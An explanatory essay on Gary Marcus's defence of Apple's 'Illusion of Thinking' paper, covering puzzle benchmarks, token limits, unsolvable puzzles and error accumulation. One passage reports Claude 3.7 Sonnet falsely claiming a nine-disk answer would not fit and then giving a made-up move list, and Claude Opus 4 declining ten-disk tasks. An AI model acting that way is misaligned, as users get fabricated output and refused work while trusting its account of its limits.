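# Gary Marcus's defence of Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper against seven rebuttals

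## The Apple paper and the seven rebuttals

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which tested AI systems that write out a long working before they answer a question. The systems solved small versions of some simple puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, took the result as evidence that building ever larger systems of this kind will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work. Many people in the field disagreed. Later that month Marcus sorted their objections into seven rebuttals and answered each in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*.

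The dispute concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text. An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of a longer one, and predicts each token from the text before it, including its own output. In 2022 researchers found that LLMs make fewer mistakes in simple logic and mathematics when a user asks them to work step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), developers trained LLMs to write out these steps without being asked. Such LLMs are called reasoning models, and the steps they write are called the thinking trace, which uses up tokens like any other text.

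### The four puzzles

Most tests of reasoning models use questions from mathematics and programming. Shojaee and colleagues distrusted such tests, partly because of results on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. People did better on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, as one would expect if the 2024 questions had leaked into their training data. There is also no systematic way to make an exam question slightly harder while keeping its logic the same, but adding a disk does this for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

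The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start on the left peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must bring the whole stack to the right peg, moving one disk at a time, taking only the top disk of a peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, numbered from 1 (the smallest) to 3, the shortest solution takes seven moves:

1. disk 1 from the left peg to the right
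2. disk 2 from the left peg to the middle
3. disk 1 from the right peg to the middle
4. disk 3 from the left peg to the right
5. disk 1 from the middle peg to the left
6. disk 2 from the middle peg to the right
7. disk 1 from the left peg to the right

Before the largest disk can move to the right peg, all the others have to move to the middle peg, and afterwards they have to move again, onto the largest disk. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks need 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

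The number of moves in Checker Jumping grows more slowly. N red checkers stand at the left of a row and N blue ones at the right, with one empty square between them, and the two colours must change places. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward over a single checker of the other colour into it, but may never move backward. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps, and 2N slides cover the remaining distance. The total is N² + 2N, or (N + 1)² − 1, so four checkers a side need 24 moves.

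In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that cannot travel empty. The boat holds two people, or three when there are more than three pairs. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Three pairs need 11 crossings. Blocks World starts with two stacks of lettered blocks and room for a third. The player moves one top block at a time and must end with a single stack in which blocks from the two original stacks alternate. In both puzzles, the number of moves grows roughly in line with N.

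The main comparison used pairs of models with the same underlying network: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched on and off, and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 (a reasoning model) and V3 (an ordinary LLM). Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller relative of R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The team collected 25 attempts per model for each puzzle at each size, extracted the list of moves from each attempt and ran it through a simulator, which checked every move against the rules and the final position against the goal. A Hanoi solution did not have to be the shortest one, but a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

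### What happened as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary LLMs did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models' longer working made them more accurate than the ordinary LLMs. Past a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it. Shojaee and colleagues call this collapse, which can be abrupt: R1 still solved 18.2% of its eight-disk towers but collapsed at nine.

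In its thinking traces for small puzzles, Claude tended to find a correct solution early and then keep trying wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles it found the correct solution late, after many wrong ones, and past the collapse it found none. The traces grew longer with puzzle size until about the point of collapse, then got shorter, although most attempts had plenty of tokens left. The Apple team took this as a sign that extra reasoning can help only up to a point; critics have a more mundane explanation involving output limits.

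The number of moves does not by itself predict where a model will fail. Claude nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair River Crossing, which takes 11, making its first mistake as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing problems are scarce on the web, so few appeared in the models' training data. This is a guess, since they could not inspect that data, but it matters for how Marcus uses the paper.

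*The Illusion of Thinking* suggests that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but concedes that its puzzles are "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". Later in 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published a revised version that corrected some of what critics had faulted. It appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The design and main findings are the same, but some of the wording is softer. For example, in one sentence, accuracy that fell to "zero" in the preprint now falls to "near-zero".

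All of these models date from early 2025 or shortly before, and their makers have long since replaced them. The experiments are evidence about those models, and new tests are needed to find out whether later ones also collapse, and where.

### Why Marcus welcomed the result

Marcus had been making a version of this argument for 27 years. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) noted that people who learn that 2 goes with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8 easily infer that 7 goes with 7. They have learned a rule that applies to any input. Marcus argued that the kinds of neural network then popular in psychology could not learn such rules. These networks could handle new items within the space their training examples covered but would fail outside it. A network that manipulated symbols and variables, as algebra does, might avoid the problem.

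The cognitive scientist Jeff Elman replied the same year, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, that "outside the training space" could mean two very different things, a new type of input or a new combination of familiar inputs. He agreed that a network cannot cope with a type of input it has never met, and pointed out that a cat raised without seeing horizontal stripes cannot cope with them either. For new combinations, he gave the example of a network trained on sentences in which "boy" never appeared as an object. Early in training, its predictions followed the statistics of the sentences it had seen, but after 10,000 training trials it predicted "boy" as a possible object of "talks to", because in other contexts the word behaved like the other words for people.

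This ambiguity never fully went away. By 2025 Marcus was framing the claim in terms of a training distribution, the range of examples on which developers have trained a model. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he granted that networks now generalise beyond it somewhat better than they did in 1998. But it is unclear whether an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi is outside the training distribution of Claude 3.7. The solution is longer than for three disks, but the rules are the same, and programs that solve the puzzle are all over the web, as Marcus himself complains. The Apple team varied the size of the puzzles, not necessarily their distance from the training data, which outsiders have no good way to measure. The River Crossing result fits Marcus's account better than the Hanoi result does.

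Marcus had no such hesitation at the time. In his first essay on the paper, *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he presented the collapse as the old weakness appearing in the newest models. He noted that Claude solved the seven-disk tower less than 80% of the time and the eight-disk tower almost never, though Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had solved the puzzle by machine in 1957. Mirzadeh had told him that even giving the models the solution algorithm did not help. Marcus also thought the paper supported Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who has argued for years that thinking traces do not always correspond to what a model actually does.

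Marcus gave a good practical warning that users who see a model solve the puzzle with four disks can mistakenly think it has found the general method. His forecast was much bolder. He wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote", though he expected LMMs to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least another decade. He admitted one weakness in his case, that plenty of people also fail with eight disks. More than 150,000 people read the essay, and rebuttals followed.

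### The list

In the order in which Marcus takes them, the seven rebuttals are:

1. Humans also have trouble with complex problems and heavy demands on memory.
2. The models could not have given the correct answers, because those answers need more tokens than the output limit allows.
3. An intern wrote the paper.
4. Bigger models might do better.
5. The models can solve the puzzles by writing code.
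6. The paper has only four examples, and at least one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, is imperfect.
7. The paper is not news, because we already knew that these models generalise poorly.

Marcus concludes that "None of the rejoinders are compelling", yet he largely concedes the facts behind them. He answers "True" to the first, fourth and seventh rebuttals and "True in some cases" to the fifth. He grants that the second is partly true, calls the third "only barely true", and doubts that any of the four puzzles is perfect. He usually disputes only whether the facts explain or excuse the models' collapse, so a critic can't refute him just by showing that the rebuttals have their facts right. His list also omits an objection that turned out to matter. Alex Lawsen argued in a widely shared comment that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

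The third and seventh rebuttals make no attempt to explain the collapse. They are about how seriously anyone should take the paper.

### "An intern wrote it"

This rebuttal is the worst of the seven, and it infuriated Marcus. The only truth in it is that Shojaee did the work during an internship at Apple, as a footnote records. Another footnote gives her and Mirzadeh equal credit. Marcus adds that she was a third-year doctoral student with many papers at leading conferences, that four of the six authors have doctorates, and that one is the distinguished machine-learning researcher Samy Bengio. He also notes that many sciences list the junior author first and the senior author last.

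Marcus's points are fair, but in most of them he answers an argument from credentials with better credentials. His last point is stronger, that the quality of the research matters more than who did it. He notes that Alfred Sturtevant was an undergraduate when he invented gene maps. Seniority was not much of a safeguard in this case either, since all six authors missed the unsolvable puzzles. Acceptance at NeurIPS is better evidence than a CV because reviewers look at the work itself, though it doesn't guarantee quality. Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reran part of the experiment and thought the preprint sloppy, but still judged it no worse than the average conference submission.

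### "We already knew that"

Marcus fully accepts the seventh rebuttal, that people already knew these models generalise poorly, because he has been saying so himself for almost thirty years. But he asks why, if everyone knew, anyone thinks the models are "the royal road to AGI". He thinks the news is that people have finally started to pay attention. He also finds it hilarious to hear "it's wrong" and "we knew it all along" simultaneously, and reports that he saw one person say both within minutes.

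Researchers already knew quite a lot of what the Apple paper reports. Kambhampati's group had tested o1 on planning problems and found the same kind of failure, and Shojaee and colleagues cite that work as closely related to theirs. They add matched pairs of models and a closer study of the traces. In a post on *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a popular blog on LLMs, described the Apple paper as a more thorough example of the many trick questions that expose failings in LLMs, and thought it had received far more attention than it warranted.

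Marcus's question, whether LLMs will lead to AGI, does not matter to someone like Willison, who cares only whether they are useful today. Marcus responded that he can still attack claims of imminent AGI even if LLMs are useful. He is right, but that gives Willison no reason to find the paper more interesting.

The charge that critics contradict themselves by calling the paper both wrong and old is weaker than it looks. The two complaints can come from different critics, who don't have to agree with each other. Even one person can consistently make both, by finding it unsurprising that accuracy falls to almost nothing as the puzzles grow, but thinking it wrong to infer from this a general inability to reason or the failure of LLMs as a route to AGI.

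Lawrence Chan holds more or less this position. He describes the paper as the latest in sixty years of claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks. His list starts with Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's proof, in the late 1960s, that a single-layer network cannot represent "exclusive or" (the function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true), and it includes Marcus's own arguments of the 1990s. Such arguments, he writes, tend to conclude that the impressive things networks do are an illusion because the networks fail in some toy setting. Chan concedes that no LLM of mid-2025 could write out the 32,767 moves for a tower of 15 disks, but he denies that this shows anything about whether LLMs can reason in general.

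Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, is harder to classify. He told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. But if a quirk of certain models produced the results, the results were right about those models. Bubeck's view may be closer than it sounds to that of Kambhampati, who told the same magazine that the Apple team had exposed a limit on how many steps a model can follow, and that newer models appear to have raised this limit, though unevenly.

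Marcus's question still has some force against anyone who concedes more than the measurement. Someone who says that of course these models generalise poorly has admitted a general weakness, and needs to explain why it will not matter. Chan argues that any agent with limited computing power relies on rules of thumb, so what matters is how well those rules carry over to the tasks people care about. Chan adds that scale and effort have overcome many past failures, such as in 2020, when GPT-3 could barely do two-digit arithmetic. Events since then have supported Chan more than Marcus. In June 2025 Marcus quoted with approval an engineer's remark that LLMs are "decent solvers of already solved problems". Eleven months later, Quanta Magazine reports, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

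## Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

The second rebuttal is that performance collapses because, past a certain puzzle size, the correct list of moves is too long to fit into one response. If so, the collapse doesn't measure how well the models reason.

Marcus calls this a clever observation. He grants that the solution for 12 disks (he writes "12 moves", evidently a slip) would be too long for some models, and that the Apple team should have addressed the problem. But the models already failed with eight disks, which need only 255 moves. This is the more useful of his two replies, and it is easy to check. He also says that well-written symbolic programs generally have no such limit and that AGI should not have one either. That reply concerns what AGI ought to be like, so it can't explain why these particular models failed.

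### How long the answers are

Apple's prompt required each move to be written as three numbers in brackets: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the most widely shared criticism of the paper, allows ten tokens per move in its current version. The budget of 64,000 tokens had to cover both the thinking trace and the answer.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to write the list once | Tokens to rewrite the list at every move |
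|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 1.3 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 336 million |

The list of moves for eight disks takes up 4% of the token budget, and the longest list that fits is the one for 12 disks. The prompt also told the models to include the complete list whenever they tried out a solution in their thinking. A model that did this once for 12 disks and then repeated the list as its answer would need 81,900 tokens, so the limit in practice may have been 11 disks, but Marcus is right that it was certainly not eight.

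The last column of the table reconstructs an assumption in the first version of Lawsen's comment, that a model had to write out the whole list of moves so far at every step. At ten tokens a move, a solution of M moves would then take 10 × M(M + 1)/2 tokens, which grows with the square of M. Lawsen put the resulting limit at seven or eight disks, almost exactly where the models collapsed. If the assumption had been right, it would have explained nearly everything about the Hanoi results.

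But as several readers pointed out, the models instead go straight to the final list for large towers. The calculation's text also gave five tokens a move, while its formula used ten. Correcting this mistake lowers the limit to six or seven disks, which is too low because DeepSeek's R1 solved some towers of eight.

In the second version, Lawsen withdrew the assumption, put the limit at 12 to 13 disks, and admitted that the collapse "occurs well before these theoretical limits". He kept his conclusion but now argued that the models stop early because they judge the answer too long, even when it would fit. This differs from his original argument that the models could not write the answer, and calculations of token counts cannot show that they chose not to.

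### A joke with some truth in it

Lawsen supplied the idea for the comment and ran the tests, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The first version named the model as an author, "C. Opus", but the site that hosts the comment does not allow this, so Lawsen removed the name.

Lawsen meant the rebuttal as a joke, according to The Decoder, and found it "kind of scary" when it went viral. In *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, Kellogg quotes Lawsen's account of how something he "intended as obvious satire" looked to many readers like an ordinary paper. Lawsen realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conferences regularly receive submissions of about this quality.

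In *Five quick updates*, Marcus called Lawsen's comment an "error-ridden joke" and compared it to the Sokal hoax of 1996, in which the physicist Alan Sokal got a nonsensical paper into a journal of cultural studies. He found it "pathetic" that people were still passing the comment around, especially as he had already answered its main claim. He had answered it on the token limit. But a joke can contain true points, and Lawsen took this one seriously enough to publish corrections. Critics blamed the mistakes on the AI, but according to the corrections, a human reader had suggested the assumption about output length that Lawsen later withdrew. Claude's draft had correctly assumed that length grows in proportion to the number of moves.

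Some of the comment's other points hold up, including that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule, while someone solving Blocks World has to choose among many possible moves. Shojaee and colleagues agree about the number of moves, but they doubt that the amount of searching explains why the models did better on some puzzles than others. They note that there are vastly fewer ways to make 11 river crossings than 255 Hanoi moves, yet the models did worse at the crossings. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because anyone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi does not need to search.

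Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the *minimum* sequence of moves, though the simulator accepted any valid one. A nearly shortest solution can be found quickly, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently as the number of blocks grows. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a harder problem than the one the Apple team marked. Lawsen did not test whether this affected the results. The revised Apple paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

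The best point in the comment concerns River Crossing, and Lawsen credits himself, not Claude, with spotting it.

### Puzzles with no solution

River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with the three-seat boat that the Apple team used. The preprint included such puzzles, and the simulator marked every attempt at them as a failure. Lawsen adds that the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the task was impossible, but he gives no example of a model recognising this.

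Six pairs cannot cross because of the rule about other people's agents. Whenever there are agents on both banks, the rule requires every actor to be on the same bank as his or her own agent. The solver can begin by taking some actors across and then sending their agents after them. Since the boat holds three people, this puts at most three complete pairs on the far bank. Someone must then bring the boat back. If one person goes alone, a pair splits up and breaks the rule, and if all the agents go back, the solver has undone the last step. So a complete pair must return, which leaves two pairs on the far bank.

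From here, taking one pair over and bringing one pair back achieves nothing. To make progress, all the agents still on the near bank must cross together, leaving their actors behind, and the boat holds only three people. With two pairs on the far bank, that allows at most five pairs in total, so the puzzle can't be solved with six.

In a new appendix, Shojaee and colleagues correct the error by keeping River Crossing below six pairs. They also remove Hanoi towers with more than 12 disks, which excludes the answers that could not fit within the output limit. These changes do not eliminate the models' failures, since Claude had already failed River Crossing with three pairs.

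The Apple paper includes a failure that neither output limits nor unsolvable puzzles can explain. The puzzle has only two pairs and can be solved in five crossings. In its thinking trace, Claude rejects several legal positions as violations, then accepts an illegal one, in which an actor is with the other pair's agent while the actor's own agent is across the river. It then declares the solution correct.

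Marcus could have made this argument, but neither *Seven replies* nor *Five quick updates* mentions River Crossing. He doubts in general terms that any of the four puzzles is perfect, which understates the problem with a test that nobody could pass.

### One hundred pairs in a four-seat boat

A group at the Spanish National Research Council repeated the River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro puzzles with two to 100 pairs and two to four boat seats, and ran each combination ten times. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats, but puzzles with four or five pairs and three seats used the most tokens and had the lowest success rates.

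A four-seat boat makes the puzzle easy. One pair can act as the crew and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. Partners always stay together, so they can't break the rule. With 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, 99 over and 98 back, but a solver who can do it with three pairs needs no new idea to do it with 100.

This method fails with three seats, because the crew leave room for only one passenger. The solver has to separate actors from agents and reunite them in the right order. With five pairs, exactly three pairs must get to the far bank, one of them must return, and then three agents must cross together. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues likewise attribute the difficulty to how few sequences of moves work at the boundary between solvable and unsolvable puzzles. In one passage they write that puzzles with three seats and more than five pairs have a *broader* range of solutions,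 but by their own rule those puzzles have none.

Closeness to the boundary can't be the whole explanation. Three pairs are also the most that can cross in a two-seat boat, yet Gemini had little trouble with boats of that size. The traditional puzzle, which is many centuries old, has three pairs and a two-seat boat, and it was probably in Gemini's training data. If so, the Apple team's suspicion that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are scarce on the web looks doubtful, at least for three pairs.

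The result with 100 pairs is also relevant to the second rebuttal. Gemini wrote out nearly 200 correct crossings, close to the 255 moves needed for eight disks. A reasoning model can therefore write a list of about that length, at least when the same pattern repeats throughout.

### Did the models give up?

Lawsen's revised rebuttal depends on the claim that the models stop early by choice. As evidence, he quotes a line from a Twitter user's replication, in which a model solving the Tower of Hanoi writes that the pattern continues and that it will stop there "to avoid making this too long".

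Lawrence Chan replicated the Tower of Hanoi test and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when given nine or more disks, would write that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand. It then gave the correct algorithm, followed by a wrong list of moves in the requested format, without having worked the moves out. The newer Claude Opus 4 called the ten-disk puzzle "extremely tedious and error prone" and regularly refused to attempt it.

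Chan thinks the thinking traces got shorter as the puzzles grew past the point of collapse because a model that does not attempt the task by hand has little left to reason about. Shojaee and colleagues had interpreted the shortening as a limit on the reasoning itself. Chan's explanation is more convincing for nine disks and up, since he looked at what the model wrote, and a model that had stopped attempting the task would be expected to leave some of its budget unused.

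But he is too generous in calling this "evidence of good judgment". The nine-disk list needs about 5,000 of the 64,000 tokens, so Claude's claim that it would not fit was wrong. Claude also gave a made-up answer after deciding not to work it out, which a person with good judgment would not do.

Chan's observation also doesn't answer Marcus's point about eight disks, because it applies only from nine disks up. At eight disks, according to the new appendix, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 (around 50, according to another passage of the paper), less than a fifth of the way through. A model that ran out of room, or stopped to save space, would instead leave a list that was correct as far as it went.

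Shojaee and colleagues also point out that with ten disks, the models sometimes made more than 100 moves before their first error, but with 12 disks they sometimes failed before move 50. This is odd because the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire shortest solution for ten. The top ten disks must reach the right peg before the eleventh can move. A model that reliably followed the standard method would therefore make the same first 1,023 moves in both puzzles.

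The Apple team concludes that the models apply the method inconsistently at different sizes. They do, but this doesn't rule out Chan's explanation for these larger towers. If Claude fills in a list of moves without working them out, errors can appear anywhere, and might well appear sooner when the task looks more hopeless. The errors at eight disks are better evidence against the second rebuttal, because Chan did not report this behaviour at that size.

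### Asking for less at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues avoided long answers by having Gemini solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. They asked for a fixed number of moves, then gave it the resulting position and asked for the next few. They ran ten trials for each size from three disks to ten. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzles became too hard, even though each request called for only a short list of moves. Long answers therefore cannot be the only reason a model cuts its working short.

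*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler test. The researchers asked for complete Hanoi solutions in a single response, with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No response hit the limit, and they concluded that token limits were not the main constraint on the models. They still repeated the estimate that Lawsen had withdrawn, in which length grows with the square of the number of moves, so they had to explain why the models used fewer tokens than it predicts. The Spanish experiment is more useful because this test rules out a hard limit on output but can't rule out that a model stops early without reaching the limit.

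That experiment has weaknesses of its own. Splitting up a puzzle can evidently add difficulties as well as remove them. A model continuing from a half-finished tower has to work out from the position of the disks how far the solution has got, which makes the task slightly different from continuing its own list of moves. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns, each inferring the position from the other's latest moves, the results were much worse. The pair struggled from as few as four disks, and in most trials they made legal moves back and forth and never finished.

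Splitting the puzzle into short stages also doesn't change the total amount of work. Gemini still had to make at least 255 correct moves to finish an eight-disk tower, and one illegal move in any stage made the attempt fail.

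## Larger models and accumulating errors

The fourth rebuttal is that bigger models might do better. Marcus accepts this and mentions a report that OpenAI's o3-pro could already solve at least one of the puzzles some of the time. But he objects that nobody can predict how big a model has to be for a puzzle of a given size, or whether any model is big enough. A model that solves a puzzle with six disks gives "the illusion of mastery" and then fails at eight. It may also fail on a slightly different task, so users end up "having to test everything, all the time". He adds that outsiders can't tell whether a bigger model is better in general or whether its developer trained it on that specific problem.

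This claim is more modest than the one Marcus first drew from the Apple paper. If nobody knows where a larger model's limit lies, we can't conclude that it lies short of AGI. Whether the limit is unpredictable depends on why a model that manages six disks would fail at eight, and the simplest explanation needs only arithmetic.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and one wrong move ruins the attempt. It gets M moves in a row right with probability p^M. A tower of N disks needs 2^N − 1 moves, so the model solves it with probability p^(2^N − 1).

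| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right will usually solve the puzzle with six disks and almost never with 12, although its accuracy per move is the same. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate, so 80% becomes 64%, then 41%, then 17%. Accuracy on whole puzzles can therefore fall steeply without any sudden loss of ability.

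Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. Its success rate drops to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99, 693 at 0.999 and 6,931 at 0.9999. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of short questions, but it lets a model complete tasks with ten times as many steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, that means about three more disks.

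If the formula held exactly, Marcus's complaint would be much weaker, because anyone could measure p on small towers and calculate where a model would fail. But the formula assumes that p is the same for every move and every size of puzzle, that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. The assumption of no recovery roughly matches Apple's marking, which failed any attempt with an illegal move, but a constant p does not fit all of Apple's data.

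A constant error rate per move fits DeepSeek's R1 quite well. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks implies that it got about 99.3% of moves right. At nine disks, the same accuracy would give a success rate of 3%, or fewer than one expected success in 25 attempts, which is enough to explain R1's collapse there.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to explain. It solved just under 80% of its seven-disk towers, from which the formula predicts about 60% at eight disks, but it almost never solved those. Its first mistake at eight disks typically came around move 40, which suggests that it got about 2% of moves wrong. At that rate it would have solved only half of its five-disk towers, but it solved nearly all of them. Claude must have got a larger share of moves wrong in the larger towers, although each move follows the same rule.

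The formula also needs a separate value of p for each puzzle. To fail 95% of the time on the 11 crossings of the three-pair River Crossing, a model would have to get about one crossing in four wrong. That error rate is possible, since choosing a safe crossing is harder than choosing a Hanoi move, but the interesting question is then why the model gets single crossings wrong so often, which accumulation does not explain.

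### Removing the randomness, supplying the method

An LLM calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Some critics suggested that, in a long answer, the model will eventually pick a bad token by chance. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token.

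Shojaee and colleagues therefore reran R1 at temperature zero, which removes random sampling. It still collapsed on all four puzzles, and on two of them it collapsed at a smaller puzzle size. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, its accuracy fell from 18.2% to zero. In Blocks World it collapsed at four blocks instead of 30; its accuracy at four blocks had been 44.1% with random sampling. The Apple team concluded that random sampling is not the main cause of the collapse.

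They are right about the randomness, but errors can still accumulate. A model can make the same mistake every time, and p is then the share of moves on which its most probable answer is correct. Each size of tower has only one prompt, so at temperature zero the model should write practically the same answer every time, and one wrong move among 255 is enough to bring its score to zero. With randomness, the answers vary, and a few may be right.

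The second test concerns the distinction between planning and execution, which Sinha and colleagues put at the centre of the dispute. Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution means carrying them out. The Apple team added a solution algorithm to the prompt, so in principle the models only had to carry out the steps. For the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm was the standard method, written out like a computer program. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before.

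Critics replied that the models already knew the famous Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so supplying it told them nothing new. That is probably true, but whether the models already knew the algorithm or got it from the prompt, they had it and still failed, so they must have failed to carry it out.

To answer the critics, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no meaningful improvement. But the algorithm they supplied is a backtracking search, which tries possible moves in turn and goes back when it gets stuck. It has no rule for choosing the right move. A model following it step by step would have to explore dead ends and keep track of them, which may well be more work than solving the puzzle its own way. So this test did not isolate execution, and the argument rests mostly on the Hanoi test.

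This is compatible with Marcus's own summary of the paper, that "LLMs can't be trusted to run algorithms" as problems grow and move away from the training distribution, because that summary is about execution. But it is harder to reconcile with the broader claim that the models have no general method.

### A task with no planning in it

Sinha and colleagues tested execution on its own. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and write the new total. They first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had them answer without showing any working.

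All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. This supports the fourth rebuttal fairly directly. The experiment also avoids Marcus's worry about problem-specific training, because the researchers chose the numbers at random.

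The models also made more mistakes per turn as the task went on. This could be because long texts are harder to work with, or because earlier mistakes led to more. To find out, the researchers rewrote the record of a model's previous answers so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. With no errors in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone has some effect. The more errors the record contained, the further accuracy fell, and larger models were no less prone to this. The researchers call the effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a network trained to predict the likeliest continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

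Self-conditioning is a poor explanation for the collapse in Apple's tests. Reasoning models, the kind Apple mainly tested, did not suffer from it. An attempt in Apple's tests also failed as soon as it included an illegal move, so later mistakes could not affect the score. Earlier mistakes could only have mattered if they were in the thinking trace or were legal moves in the wrong direction.

Reasoning models could also do far more additions within a single response. DeepSeek's V3, answering without any working, could not do four. R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100. R1 and GPT-5 came out in the same year, which shows how quickly such a limit can shift. These figures can't be converted into Hanoi disks, because an addition is not equivalent to a Hanoi move.

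Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures of execution "should not be misinterpreted as the inability to reason". They argue that the models Apple tested must have had the correct plan, since they followed it for many steps. This argument is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi but much less convincing for River Crossing, where Claude could make a mistake almost immediately.

### A million moves without a mistake

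One remedy for accumulating errors is to catch them at each move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using a tower of 20 disks. Their system made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly.

The system makes separate calls to an LLM for each move. Each call includes only what the model needs for that move, without the record of earlier ones, and returns the move and the resulting position. The system throws away answers that show signs of trouble, such as the wrong format, and repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

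If each vote is right 99% of the time (p = 0.99), requiring a lead of three votes reduces errors to about one in a million moves, and requiring a lead of four reduces them to about one in 100 million. With a lead of four, the system would finish the 20-disk tower 99% of the time. The same model without voting would have an 8% chance of finishing a tower of eight disks.

Meyerson and colleagues found that they could use fairly small, ordinary LLMs instead of the most advanced reasoning models. Bigger models may do better, which is the fourth rebuttal, but in this case a small model did better because of how the researchers used it.

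### Where voting fails

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, and Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that in Checker Jumping it sometimes isn't. In their prompt, they explained how to choose a move, which Apple's backtracking search had not done. They described the patterns that permanently block the board and explained that any legal move that avoids them is correct.

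They then repeatedly asked the models for a single move from each position on the way to the solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step, even with 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it got most steps right almost every time, but on larger boards it got a few "hard steps" wrong more than half the time. On those steps the wrong answer tends to win the vote, and adding votes makes this more likely. GPT-5.2 also had hard steps, though the models mostly failed on different ones.

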